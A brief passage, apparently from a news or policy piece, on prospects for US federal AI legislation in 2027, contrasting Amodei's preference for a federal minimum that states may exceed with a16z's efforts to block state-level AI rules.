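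Congress could change that in 2027. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses from January, though Trump could still veto a bill. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, whereas a16z has worked to stop states from making their own rules.
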